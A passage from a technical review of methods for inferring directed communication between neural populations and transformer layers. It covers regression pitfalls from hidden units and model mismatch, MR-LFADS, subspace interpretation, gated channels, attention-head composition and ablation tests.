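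The zero in the top right corner represents the missing connection from $y$ to $x$. In the two-way circuit, the same calculation returns 0.3 in both off-diagonal entries. Linear Granger causality relies on this regression, which doesn't need much data here. With 1,000 steps, the standard error of the weight from $y$ to $x$ is about 0.025.

Correlations become even less informative as the loop gets stronger. With both cross-connections at a weight of 0.49, the lag-one correlation is 0.97 in each direction, almost as high as if each unit copied its neighbour. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026) explains why. As recurrence gets stronger, longer paths through the network contribute to the covariation of each pair of neurons, so a pair's correlation depends less on its own connection. The paper measures recurrence by the spectral radius, the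 size of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of effective connections. In the two-unit circuit, the spectral radius is 0.5 with one connection, 0.8 with both at 0.3 and 0.99 with both at 0.49. At 1, the variance of the activity would grow without limit.

### When a unit goes unrecorded

The regression recovers the weights only because the noise at each step is unrelated to the past. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ are not connected to each other, but a third unit $z$ feeds both with a weight of 0.3 and keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next. If the analyst records only $x$ and $y$, regressing each unit on both units' pasts gives a weight of 0.17 in each direction between them, and self-weights of 0.67 instead of 0.5.

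The false weights appear because $y$'s current value is evidence about $z$, which will push $x$ at the next step. More data would only make the estimate of 0.17 more precise. Adding more lags doesn't reduce the influence of $y$'s past to zero either, because it still helps to estimate $z$. The slowness of $z$ is essential here. If $z$ had no memory, the false weights would vanish and only a correlation within each step would remain. (In the earlier hidden-driver example, a signal without memory caused false influence because it reached the two units at different times.)

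Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, derive the size of the error for a single neuron. Its activity $r_t$ depends on its own past with weight $a$, on a stimulus and on a hidden signal $\ell z_t$ that keeps a fraction $g$ of its value from step to step. If the stimulus has no memory, the error in the estimated weight is

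$$\hat a - a = \frac{g}{1-ga}\cdot\frac{\ell^2\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]}{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}.$$

For example, if $a$ is 0.5, $g$ is 0.9 and the hidden signal has a tenth of the neuron's variance, the error is 0.16, so the estimate is 0.66. If the stimulus also persists over time and all the weights and persistences are positive, the regression underestimates the influence of the stimulus too. It attributes part of the outside influence to the recorded neurons.

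Adding a hidden variable to the model isn't enough to solve the problem. In a version of the model without time, Sachdeva and colleagues show that many combinations of coupling, stimulus and hidden weights fit the data equally well. Yet 30 fits from different random starting points clustered around nearly the same wrong answer, with the coupling between neurons too strong and the influence of the stimulus too weak, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that a fitted model is correct.

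Knowing which connections are absent did help. If there are at least as many zero weights as hidden variables, and a further condition on the rank of a matrix holds, only one set of weights fits both the data and the known zeros. In simulations with the true zeros supplied, errors fell by an order of magnitude. Estimating the zeros from the data worked slightly less well. Without the zeros, the model with a hidden variable was about as inaccurate as the model without one.

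The direction of the error is harder to predict in real recordings. Sachdeva and colleagues applied the corrected method to recordings from 106 neurons in monkey visual cortex and 128 electrodes on rat auditory cortex. As expected, the estimated influence of the stimulus rose relative to coupling. But the average size of the coupling weights also rose, even though the uncorrected method had overestimated them in the simulations. They suggest the results differ because the real recordings contain both positive and negative correlations, while the simulations had only positive ones.

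In an artificial network, the architecture shows which connections are absent, and the analyst can record any unit. If the network is too wide to record in full, it may help to record a different random subset of neurons at each moment, as *A shotgun sampling solution for the common input problem* (2013) proposes. The data eventually include every neuron, so the analyst can distinguish a direct connection from a shared input. In simulations, the paper's algorithm quickly inferred the connections in spiking networks of thousands of neurons.

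### Errors that remain when every unit is recorded

Recording every neuron doesn't remove the problem if the fitted model has the wrong form. Das and Fiete show in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly coupled recurrent circuits* that whenever the model used for inference differs from the dynamics that produced the data, even sophisticated methods with large amounts of data from every neuron tend to infer connections between strongly correlated but unconnected neurons.

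A linear regression can indicate a connection between two units when none exists. For example, a slow signal $u$, normally distributed with variance 1, barely changes from one step to the next. It feeds two units that have no connection to each other, and each unit outputs $u^3$ plus independent noise of variance 3. A linear regression that predicts the first unit's next value from all three signals gives a weight of 0.6 to $u$, 0.4 to the first unit's own past and 0.4 to the second unit, although only the connection from $u$ exists. The regression can't cube $u$, but the second unit's activity contains $u^3$, so including it improves the prediction.

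Linear regressions on nonlinear recurrent layers have this mismatch, and more data won't correct it. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) describes a possible remedy, which is to push the network far from its usual state with a simple suppressive input and record the activity shortly afterwards. Units that normally rise and fall together may then vary separately for a few steps, which makes their effects easier to distinguish. In an artificial network, one could set the hidden state to an unusual value and record the next few steps.

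Information about the wiring also helps. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports a test on a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one population of neurons drives another. A model with no constraints largely missed the connections between the populations and relied on recurrent connections within the second one, which don't exist. The researchers then constrained a model with a yes-or-no list of the connections between the populations and ruled out any within the second. This model recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections, with an estimation error more than 30 times smaller. The recovered strengths are the more impressive result, because the constraints had already ruled out the false recurrence.

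Inference can partly succeed despite model mismatch. *Latent kinetic Ising models of neural spike trains* (2026) tested a deliberately mismatched model on 98 seconds of activity from a simulated network of 40 neurons, and the model recovered part of the sparse wiring. But the researchers recorded every neuron and gave each one its own external input, so the test included no hidden units or shared inputs.

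Measuring transfer entropy between single units or between groups can also change the result. *Using Transfer Entropy to Understand Information Flow and Connectivity in Neural Networks* (Zheng, 2022) simulated networks with known connections. In a two-unit network, transfer entropy correctly distinguished mutual inhibition from inhibition in one direction. But in a larger spiking network, where strong excitation and inhibition balance each other, a connection between two neurons didn't predict any transfer between them. Measuring transfer between clusters of neurons recovered the direction of the connections between clusters. Zheng also found that units with firing rates near zero transferred little information, even if they had many outgoing connections. For an artificial network, this suggests starting with whole layers or groups of units, and checking for silent units before interpreting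 a low transfer entropy.

### When the receiver generates its own activity

Recurrence within a single layer can also make linear measures fail, even when no signal returns to the source. In *Between-area communication through the lens of within-area neuronal dynamics*, Gozel and Doiron simulated two networks of 50,000 spiking neurons each, a sender that projected to a receiver and got no input back. They sampled 50 neurons from each network, counted spikes in 50-millisecond intervals and used reduced-rank regression to predict the receiver's activity from the sender's.

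Inhibition normally kept the activity in both networks irregular and only weakly correlated. When Gozel and Doiron made inhibition reach further or act more slowly in one network, large patterns of activity formed across it. This improved the prediction if the network was the sender, because its patterns spread to the receiver, but made the prediction worse if the network was the receiver. The rank chosen by cross-validation rose and fell with the score, although the connections between the networks stayed the same. A change in the score or the rank therefore doesn't show that the connections have changed.

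The score fell for different reasons depending on the kind of disturbance. With far-reaching inhibition in the receiver, the sender still controlled the overall pattern of activity, but the relation was nonlinear. To show this, Gozel and Doiron gave a network two inputs separately and then their sum. In a linear network, the response to the sum would equal the sum of the responses. With far-reaching inhibition, these differed by 5.3 spikes per second on average, compared with 1.1 for slow inhibition.

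With slow inhibition, the relation was close to linear, but the receiver added activity of its own. Gozel and Doiron replayed the same sender activity twice and changed only the receiver's starting voltages. The large-scale patterns in the receiver differed between runs, so the sender's activity alone couldn't have determined them. With far-reaching inhibition, the timing of individual spikes changed but the large-scale patterns did not.

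Both tests are easy to run on an artificial network. If the target layer responds very differently to the same source activity when its initial state changes, part of its activity is generated internally. If its responses are reproducible but the response to two combined inputs isn't the sum of the responses to each, a linear map will underestimate the source's influence. In an ordinary recording, both cases would give a low $R^2$, which can't distinguish them.

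Clark and Beiran (2025), in *Structure of activity in multiregion recurrent neural networks*, reach a related conclusion about the sending side. They analyse large regions with random internal connections, joined to one another by connections of rank one. The signal that region $\nu$ sends to region $\mu$ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ in region $\nu$, $n_i$ is that neuron's weight in the connection to $\mu$ and $N$ is the number of neurons in the region. If the pattern of activity has nothing to do with the weights, the terms mostly cancel and the sum shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 10,000 neurons, such a pattern sends a signal roughly a hundredth as large as a well-aligned pattern of the same strength.

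A region can therefore be very active and still send almost nothing through a strong connection. For a signal to pass from one region through a second to a third, the pattern the first region imposes on the second must overlap with the pattern the third reads. Clark and Beiran also show that strong internal activity interferes with this relay, so generating activity and transmitting it often conflict. Low-rank connections of this kind would explain why V2 follows only a few dimensions of V1 activity, but the researchers acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

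### How feedback changes the predictive subspace

In *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication*, Pal, Rawat and colleagues (2025) calculate what reduced-rank regression would find in a circuit with connections in both directions. They model V1 and V2 as two recurrent networks in which the surrounding activity scales each neuron's response, and derive the prediction scores for 30 neurons per area directly from the circuit's equations. As in the recordings of Semedo and colleagues, predicting V2 from V1 takes fewer dimensions than predicting one group of V1 neurons from another.

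They then strengthened the feedback from V2 to V1. V1 became better at predicting V2 and worse at predicting other V1 neurons, while the number of dimensions hardly changed. Similarly, in the two-unit circuit, a connection from $y$ to $x$ raised the score for predicting $y$ from $x$ at the same step. An experimenter who assumed that V1 was the source would probably interpret the improvement as stronger feedforward communication, even though only the feedback had changed.

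Strengthening the input to V1 instead lowered both scores. So if the theory is right, measuring both might help distinguish a change in feedback from a change in input. However, one of the theory's simplifying assumptions is that the feedback weights are the transpose of the feedforward weights, which makes the two directions use matching patterns. Real brains and most trained networks needn't have this symmetry, so feedback could affect the dimensions differently in them.

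### Models with one recurrent network per region

Another approach is to build a model that contains the loop. MR-LFADS, which Liu, Sacks and Golub (2025), in *Accurate Identification of Communication Between Multiple Interacting Neural Populations*, introduced, fits a separate recurrent network to each recorded region and estimates the messages that pass between them. (The name stands for "multi-region latent factor analysis via dynamical systems".) The state $g^i_t$ of the network for region $i$ follows

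$$g^i_t = \mathrm{GRU}^i\!\left(g^i_{t-1},\ \{m^{j\to i}_t\}_{j\neq i},\ u^i_t\right),$$

where GRU is a common type of recurrent network, $m^{j\to i}_t$ is the message from region $j$ and $u^i_t$ is an estimated input from outside the recording. The state determines the region's predicted activity $r^i_t$. The average message from region $j$ is a linear function of $r^j_t$ plus a constant, so the model can send only what is present in its reconstruction of that region's activity.

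Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the information in the messages and outside inputs. The penalty on outside inputs is about ten times as large, so the model uses a message whenever a recorded region can supply the same information. Each step's estimates use only activity up to that step. After training, the average size of each message gives a table of directed links with a separate entry for each direction, so equal traffic in both directions doesn't cancel out as it does in net measures.

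Liu and colleagues tested the method on 37 simulated networks whose connections and messages they knew. They compared it with reduced-rank regression and two models of change over time, mp-srSLDS and MR-SDS. In mp-srSLDS, each region switches between several sets of linear rules, and MR-SDS is a version with nonlinear rules.

In the first simulation, each of three regions received a private stimulus and a delayed copy of another region's stimulus. MR-LFADS recovered the links accurately without being given any stimulus. The two comparison models received all the stimuli as inputs to every region, as is common practice, and their estimated links were less accurate. Because every region already had the stimuli, these models could reproduce the activity with little or no communication between regions. The same thing could happen in a model of a language model's layers if every layer were given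 the text.

The second simulation had one region that passed on a stimulus and another that added it up over time to reach a decision. MR-LFADS found only the true link. The other methods found a false link in the opposite direction, and so did two variants of MR-LFADS that took messages from the model's internal variables instead of the predicted activity. Those variables can contain computations that the recorded region never performs. For instance, the sending region's model could add up the stimulus itself and send the decision. The variants reproduced the activity as well as the standard version did, so the quality of the fit did not reveal the false link.

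For a broader test, Liu and colleagues trained 35 networks of three or four regions with random connections on various cognitive tasks. The next table shows how each alternative compared with standard MR-LFADS. "Similar" means the difference wasn't statistically significant.

| Alternative | Strength of links | Recovery of the true messages | Absence of extra information in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
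| MR-LFADS, messages from an intermediate layer | worse | worse | worse |
| MR-LFADS, messages from the internal state | similar | worse | worse |
| MR-SDS | worse | worse | similar |
| mp-srSLDS | worse | worse | worse |
| Reduced-rank regression | worse | similar | worse |

Reduced-rank regression recovered the content of the true messages surprisingly well, although its estimates also contained information that the regions hadn't sent. Liu and colleagues supplied the true delays between regions, which helped. But if the delays are known, as they are in an artificial network, the much simpler method may be good enough to find out what a message contains.

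These simulations were probably easier than real data. The regions in the first two were GRU networks, the same type that MR-LFADS uses to model them, so there was little of the mismatch between model and circuit that causes the errors Das and Fiete describe. Liu and colleagues did introduce some mismatch by using a stimulus with a different distribution from the one the model assumes.

Liu and colleagues then trained the model on recordings from five groups of brain regions in mice that were making decisions about sounds. In some trials, the experimenters had used light to silence part of the motor cortex. Liu and colleagues left those trials out of the training data, then imitated the silencing by setting all messages from that area to zero. The model correctly predicted that the parts of the thalamus with strong connections to the area would change most, the midbrain reticular nucleus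 would change least, and the other two groups would fall in between.

This is better evidence than a good fit to ordinary trials, because a model with the wrong links could reproduce normal activity and still fail when one area goes silent. However, a random ranking of the four groups would get the top and bottom right one time in twelve. Anatomy alone would also have suggested that the strongly connected thalamus would change most. The test is stronger evidence for the combined effect of the motor area's outgoing links than for any link between the other regions.

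Liu and colleagues also fitted the model to three of the regions from five random starting points. The estimated link strengths were consistent across fits, both in the standard version and in the variant that reads messages from the internal state. Message content was more consistent in the standard version. This consistency makes the results more reproducible but doesn't show that they are correct, since Sachdeva and colleagues' 30 fits were also consistent but wrong.

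The main remaining difficulty is an unrecorded region that drives several recorded ones. MR-LFADS can represent the unrecorded region's signal as a separate outside input to each recorded region, but its penalties favour a message between recorded regions if one of them already carries the signal. Liu and colleagues say that recordings of normal activity can't resolve this, and that other data may need different penalties. Refitting the model with several ratios between the two penalties would at least show which links depend on the ratio.

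## Interpreting the directions a model recovers

Fitting a low-rank map determines only the subspace that the map's directions span. The fit alone therefore doesn't justify naming individual directions, for instance by saying that one carries a text's topic and another its sentiment.

### Why individual axes are arbitrary

Mixing the $r$ columns of $U$ with any invertible matrix $L$, and adjusting $V$ to match, leaves the map $W = UV^\top$ unchanged:

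$$(UL)\,(VL^{-\top})^\top = U L L^{-1} V^\top = UV^\top ,$$

where $L^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $L$. If one pair of axes corresponds to topic and sentiment, another pair corresponds to topic plus sentiment and topic minus sentiment, and no amount of data can favour either pair.

The axes a program returns therefore depend on a convention. Reduced-rank regression (RRR) gives perpendicular target axes, ordered by predicted variance, and source axes along which the signals are uncorrelated. In an appendix, Wu and Pillow suggest applying a singular value decomposition to the fitted map, which makes both sets of axes perpendicular and orders them by weight. The two conventions list the channels of the two-channel example (weights 2 and 1, source variances 1 and 9) in opposite orders. If the source units are correlated, the axes themselves can differ.

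Comparing two fits axis by axis can therefore be misleading. If one fit returns the axes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and another returns the same axes rotated by 45 degrees, the subspaces are identical, but every axis in the first fit has an absolute cosine of about 0.71 with every axis in the second, which looks like partial agreement. A better method is to use perpendicular unit-length axes for each subspace as the columns of matrices $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, then compute the singular values of $Q_1^\top Q_2$. These are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces, and in this example both equal 1. For two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 768-unit layer, the average squared cosine is $10/768$, or about 0.013.

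Even the subspace is uncertain in directions where the source doesn't vary, such as the difference between the identical units $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the report's first example.

### Communication strength and alignment

Some quantities don't depend on the choice of axes. Wu and Pillow define the communication fraction as the variance of the map's predictions divided by the total variance of the target:

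$$\mathrm{CF} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top \Sigma_X W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_Y)},$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are the covariance matrices of the two layers and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. For ordinary RRR, this equals $R^2$ on the data used for fitting. The two separate when the analyst adds a ridge penalty. With $\lambda/T = 1$ in the two-channel example, ridge halves the first weight and keeps 90% of the second, so the communication fraction falls from 0.57 to 0.36 while $R^2$ falls only to 0.52. On new data, an overfitted map can even have a large communication fraction and a negative $R^2$, because its predictions vary a lot but are wrong. The fraction is therefore no substitute for held-out $R^2$.

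Wu and Pillow's input alignment index measures whether the map gives its largest weights to the directions in which the source varies most. Let $s_i$ be the singular values of $W$ and $\sigma_i^2$ the variances of the source along its $m$ principal components, both from largest to smallest. The index compares the predicted variance with the most and the least that the same weights could produce if one rotated them:

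$$\alpha_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top \Sigma_X W) - \sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i^2\,\sigma_{m+1-i}^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i^2\,\sigma_i^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i^2\,\sigma_{m+1-i}^2}.$$

It ranges from 0 to 1 and has no value when the source varies equally in every direction.

The output alignment index needs a different maximum and minimum, because the map can't predict more variance along a target direction than the target has there. Let $\tau_j^2$ be the target's variance along its $j$th principal component and $\gamma_j^2$ the part that the map predicts. The raw score is $\sum_j \gamma_j^2 \tau_j^2$. Its maximum comes from assigning the total predicted variance to the target's largest components first, filling each up to its own variance, and its minimum comes from starting with the smallest. The index is again the raw score minus the minimum, divided by the maximum minus the minimum.

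In the two-channel example, the full map predicts a variance of $4 + 9 = 13$. Rotating the weights could give as much as $4 \times 9 + 1 \times 1 = 37$ or as little as $4 \times 1 + 1 \times 9 = 13$, so the input index is 0. On the output side, the target variances are 18 and 5, and the raw score is $9 \times 18 + 4 \times 5 = 182$. The maximum is $13 \times 18 = 234$ and the minimum is $5 \times 5 + 8 \times 18 = 169$, which gives an index of 0.2. The results at rank one, where RRR keeps only channel 2, are very different:

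| Quantity | Rank one | Rank two |
|---|---|---|
| Communication fraction | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Input alignment | 1 | 0 |
| Output alignment | 1 | 0.2 |

Adding a second channel moves the input index from one extreme to the other, although the first channel hasn't changed. The target can use the source's main direction even when the input index is 0. Here, the full map uses that direction but gives more weight to the smaller one. Reports of these indices should give the rank and preferably show how the indices change with it. In a transformer, a low-rank map from one residual-stream state to the next will also score close to 1 on input alignment through copying alone, so the indices are more useful for maps that predict a layer's update.

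### Decoding known variables

To find out what a subspace carries, an analyst can train decoders, simple models that predict a known property of the input from the activity $x$. One decoder receives the $r$ numbers $Q^\top x$, where the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit-length axes for the predictive subspace. Another receives the private part, $x - QQ^\top x$. If the first can identify the language of a text in held-out documents and the second can't, the predictive subspace probably carries information about which language the text is in.

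The comparison can mislead because the private part is usually much larger than the predictive subspace. A 10-dimensional subspace of a 768-unit layer leaves 758 private dimensions, so a decoder trained on the private part gets far more inputs. Random sets of 10 private dimensions are a fairer comparison. Comparing the predictive subspace with the layer's top 10 principal components is also useful, because it shows whether the subspace does better than the directions that vary most.

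A variable that can be decoded from the private dimensions may also reach the target. Suppose the source contains $x_1 = c + n_1$ and $x_2 = c + n_2$, where $c$ is the variable and the noise terms are independent with equal variance, and the target copies $x_1$. The direction of $x_2$ is private and predicts $c$ as well as $x_1$ does, but the target still receives $c$ through $x_1$.

Even when a variable can be decoded from the predictive subspace, the target may not use it. Suppose the target depends on a direction that responds to accented letters. A decoder could use this direction to recognise French quite accurately, because French text contains many accents. But a French sentence without accents would have no effect on the target through this direction. The target uses accents, and the decoder succeeds only because accents and language are correlated in the data. Testing the decoder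 on French text without accents would reveal the problem, but the analyst would first have to think of accents.

Recordings from rats provide a real example of a variable that is present at an early stage and absent later. In *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, rats heard a sound that combined a high or low pitch with a noise from the left or right. Only one feature determined the correct response, and the relevant feature changed between blocks of trials. Decoders could recover both features from auditory cortex, but prefrontal cortex encoded only the relevant one. An analyst who decoded the irrelevant feature from auditory cortex would have been wrong to conclude that prefrontal cortex received it.

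The researchers also trained decoders in one context and tested them in the other. Decoders trained when a feature was irrelevant worked in both contexts, while those trained when it was relevant worked much better when it was relevant. They conclude that auditory cortex represents each feature along one axis in both contexts and adds activity along a second axis when the feature matters. A decoder trained on all trials together could have missed this difference.

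### Channels that depend on context

A joint map can need many dimensions even when separate maps for each condition need few, as with the ten image classes described earlier. A gated channel causes a different error, because a single map averages over its open and closed states. Let $x$ have variance 1, and let $z$ be independent of $x$ and equal to $+1$ in one context and $-1$ in the other, with both contexts equally common. If the target is $y = (1 + z)\,x$, the slope is 2 in the first context and 0 in the second. A regression on all the data gives a slope of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.5. A channel that is always open but noisy could give the same slope and $R^2$.

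Gating doesn't require changing the weights. In the rat study's network models, context shifted some neurons to a flatter part of their input-output function, where a given change in input changes the output less. One group of neurons passed on its preferred feature only in one context, and a second group did so only in the other. The model of auditory cortex could therefore send only the relevant feature to the model of prefrontal cortex through fixed connections. The single-area model also predicted how the groups' firing rates before the sound should depend on context, and the researchers found a similar pattern in the rats' auditory cortex. ReLU units could produce the same effect, because a strongly negative input from the context holds them at zero.

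*Decomposing the modulation of interactions between neuronal populations* (2026) extends RRR to estimate gating directly. Its model predicts the target from a source $x$ and a modulator $z$, which can be a set of behavioural measurements or the activity of a third group of neurons:

$$\hat{y} = A^\top x' + B^\top z + \sum_i (c_i^\top z)\,(a_i^\top x')\,b_i .$$

Here $x'$ is the part of the source that $z$ doesn't predict linearly. The matrix $A$ is the average map from source to target, and $B$ contains the modulator's direct effects. Each term in the sum is a "multiplicative interaction channel", in which the modulator pattern $c_i$ controls how strongly the source pattern $a_i$ predicts the target pattern $b_i$. In the example above, $A$ is 1 and the gated term is $zx$, which accounts for the half of the variance that the average map doesn't explain.

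The fitting procedure first uses ridge RRR to remove the modulator's linear effects from both source and target. It then fits the average map, and after that fits the gated channels to what is left, updating one of the source, target and modulator patterns at a time while holding the other two fixed. Cross-validation selects the number of channels. The low-rank form keeps the number of gating weights manageable. With 768 variables in each of the three groups, each channel needs 2,304 weights, whereas an unrestricted model would need about 453 million.

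In a simulation with two source signals, one drove the target directly and the modulator gated the other. The new model detected the gated connection, whereas RRR explained none of the target's variance from the gated signal, however strong that connection was. Without a significance test, the procedure found gated channels in 34% of the simulations that had none, but the full procedure, which includes the test, produced no such false positives.

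Gating can also remove some of the mixing ambiguity. If running speed gates one channel and pupil size gates another, and the two vary separately, any mixture of the channels will respond to both gates and no longer fit the model's form. A 1977 theorem by J. B. Kruskal gives conditions under which such a three-way model has only one solution, apart from the order and scaling of its channels. Several channels can still mix if the model has only a single scalar modulator.

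The paper also measures how each gated channel relates to the average map. If $\theta_x$ is the angle between $a_i$ and the source subspace of the average map, and $\theta_y$ is the corresponding angle for the target, then a share $\cos^2\theta_x\cos^2\theta_y$ of the channel's strength lies inside both subspaces. A share $\sin^2\theta_x\cos^2\theta_y$ connects new source patterns (those outside the source subspace) to target patterns inside the target subspace, and the other two combinations cover new target patterns. With 50 source units, small errors in $a_i$ tended to make source patterns look new when they weren't. Subtracting the values expected for random directions corrected this but also hid a real new component that made up a quarter of a channel. Refitting the model with its patterns confined to the average map's subspaces was slower but recovered the right answer.

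The researchers then recorded axons from the anterior cingulate area, part of prefrontal cortex, together with a type of inhibitory neuron in the primary visual cortex of mice. The modulator combined pupil size and running speed. They found significant gating in 13 of 28 sessions, where it explained an average of 0.7% of the variance in the visual neurons' activity. Confining the visual patterns to the average map's subspace made no significant difference to the explained variance, but confining the prefrontal patterns reduced it. They conclude that behavioural state changes which prefrontal patterns interact with a fairly stable set of visual patterns. However, the effect is small, and a non-significant difference is only weak evidence that the visual patterns stay the same.

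They avoid the word "communication" for the subspaces of the average map because the regression compares source and target at the same moment, so it detects activity that varies together, not transmission. They also describe the gated channels as correlational. They chose the prefrontal axons as the source on anatomical grounds.

### Channels in a transformer's weights

A transformer's attention heads are gated channels by design, so a fixed linear map from source to target can only capture their average effect. But researchers can also look for channels in the transformer's weights.

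Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found channels of one or two dimensions between attention heads in GPT-2 small. Each head has a query-key matrix, which determines where it attends, and an output-value matrix, which determines what it moves. To measure how well an earlier head's output matrix $W_1$ matches a matrix $W_2$ that a later head uses to read the residual stream, they started from the composition score of Elhage and colleagues:

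$$\frac{\lVert W_1W_2\rVert}{\lVert W_1\rVert\,\lVert W_2\rVert}.$$

For whole heads the score was very noisy, and pairs known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split each matrix into 64 components of rank one. For example, if an earlier head writes in 64 directions with equal strength and a later head reads only one of them, the score for the whole head is $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$, while the score for the relevant component is 1.

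One test of the components used a task with a known circuit. In a typical prompt, John and Mary go to a store, and the model should complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". "Inhibition heads" reduce a later "mover head's" attention to the repeated name, and the mover head copies the other name. In one inhibition head, a single component's composition score with the mover head was five standard deviations above the average for components. Removing the highest-scoring component from one inhibition head generally lowered the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%. Replacing a head's output with a scaled version of its component's output direction could switch the mover head's attention between the first and second names. This suggests that the channel carries a position in the list of names rather than the name itself.

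Feucht, Wallace and Bau used weights to find larger subspaces with a recognisable meaning. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), they summed the output-value matrices of 80 attention heads in Llama-2-7b that copy word meanings, and multiplied the model's activations by the result. In the transformed space, the vector for "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" should be closest to "Beijing". Such analogies worked 80% of the time, compared with 47% in the original activations. A similar matrix from heads that copy exact tokens worked better for spelling changes, such as "code" to "coding". These results suggest what the subspaces represent, but don't show that any particular later layer relies on them.

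### From weights to attention on a particular prompt

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, combined weights with activity to explain why a head attends from one position to another. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual-stream states at the two positions and $\Omega$ is the head's query-key matrix, the raw attention score is

$$x_i^\top\Omega\,x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i^\top u_k)\,(v_k^\top x_j),$$

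where $u_k$, $v_k$ and $\sigma_k$ come from the singular value decomposition of $\Omega$. Each term multiplies activity at one position by activity at the other, much like a term in the gated model.

For each pair of positions, Franco and Crovella subtracted the average score of the other available positions from the pair's score, which gives a linear measure of the head's preference. They then found the smallest set of singular directions whose contributions add up to this preference, and the smallest set of earlier components that supply the activity in those directions. The method traces a circuit from a single run of the model.

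*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) refined the method. The earlier version chose directions and components separately, and its linear measure brought in components that the attention didn't depend on. The new version ranks every pair of one component and one direction by its effect on the actual attention weight, then removes pairs in that order until the weight falls below a threshold. On the task with the two names, this cut the average circuit in Gemma-2 2B from 7,086 connections to 215.

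Most of the remaining signals used only one singular direction. This is some evidence that these axes are more than a convention, since the query and key matrices that make up $\Omega$ have the same mixing ambiguity as $U$ and $V$. However, the procedure searches only among singular directions and stops as soon as the attention has fallen far enough, which favours signals with few directions.

Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal and a judge test the description on new examples. For 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the judge accepted the description significantly more often for text that strongly activated the signal than for random text. A description can pass this test and still be quite inaccurate. The median accuracy of the descriptions was between 0.60 and 0.70, depending on the model.

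### Where weights and activity disagree

The strongest direction in a weight matrix isn't necessarily the one that matters for a task. Merullo and colleagues measured a mover head's preference as its attention to the right name minus its attention to the wrong one. This preference averaged about 0.7. It was about 0.3 when they kept only the component of each inhibition head that best matched the mover head, and 0.04 when they kept only the component with the largest singular value.

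A strong match between two heads can also be irrelevant to the task. One component of another head, 8.3, closely matched the mover head, but removing it changed the preference by less than 0.01. Its attention patterns suggest that it marks plausible continuations of a text, which might matter on other inputs. It would probably look unimportant in a regression on the two-name prompts, but might not in a regression on ordinary text. Conversely, Merullo and colleagues found no clear channel in the weights between a head that attends to the previous token and an "induction head", which continues repeated sequences, although earlier research had established that such heads work together.

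Weights and activity can also give different numbers of dimensions. The summed matrix of Feucht and colleagues has full rank, 4,096, but keeping only its 256 strongest directions didn't reduce accuracy on the analogies. Its rank therefore greatly overstates the number of dimensions these tasks need.

The same components can use different channels on different prompts. Franco and colleagues gave models the two-name task in four languages and found that many of the same heads took part in each language, but the signals between them often differed. In GPT-2, the signals also depended on which name came first. A map fitted to all the prompts together would average over these differences, and the weights alone wouldn't reveal them.

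Some disagreements between the two methods arise because a composition score measures only the direct path from one head to another through the residual stream. A regression between the same heads also picks up indirect paths through the layers in between, as well as correlations from shared inputs. A predictive direction with no counterpart in the later head's weights could therefore come from an indirect path, or from shared inputs without any influence of one head on the other.

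## Testing a claimed flow by intervention

A fitted map can pick out directions of source activity that predict the target only because both layers respond to the same input. To test whether the target depends on those directions, an analyst can change the source activity along them and run the later layers. If the target changes, the source influences it, because the analyst changed nothing else.

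### Removing the predictive subspace

Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit-length axes for the predictive subspace, and let $\mu$ be the average source vector. The test has four steps:

1. Fit the map on one set of documents or trials and compute $Q$.
2. Run the network on held-out inputs. At the source layer, replace each activation vector $h$ with $h' = h - QQ^\top(h-\mu)$, which sets the activity in the predictive subspace to its average and leaves the private dimensions alone.
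3. Measure how much the target changes, and how much the network's output changes, for example as a rise in perplexity.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many random subspaces that have the same number of dimensions and hold the same amount of variance.

If the predictive subspace has a larger effect than each of 99 random subspaces, the $p$-value is 0.01. If the target is a linear function of the source, the map also predicts that removing the subspace will change the target by $-W^\top(h-\mu)$ along the target directions that the map covers. Checking this prediction for each input is a stricter test than checking whether the target changed at all.

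The random subspaces need the same variance as the predictive one because removing a lot of activity usually does more damage than removing a little. Suppose a 10-dimensional predictive subspace of a 768-unit layer holds 40% of the variance. A random 10-dimensional subspace holds 1.3% on average, so the squared change to the source is about 30 times as large when the predictive subspace is removed. To correct this, one can draw the random directions mostly from the leading principal components and keep only the sets with the right variance. If the private dimensions don't contain enough variance, one can weaken the main intervention instead. Removing 18% of the activity in the predictive subspace changes the source by about as much as removing all the activity in the random one, since $0.18^2 \times 40\% \approx 1.3\%$.

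In a transformer, the target should be a later block's update, as in the regressions, rather than a later layer's state. The layer 6 state contains a copy of the layer 5 state, so removing a direction at layer 5 also removes it from that copy, even if the block in between does not use that direction.

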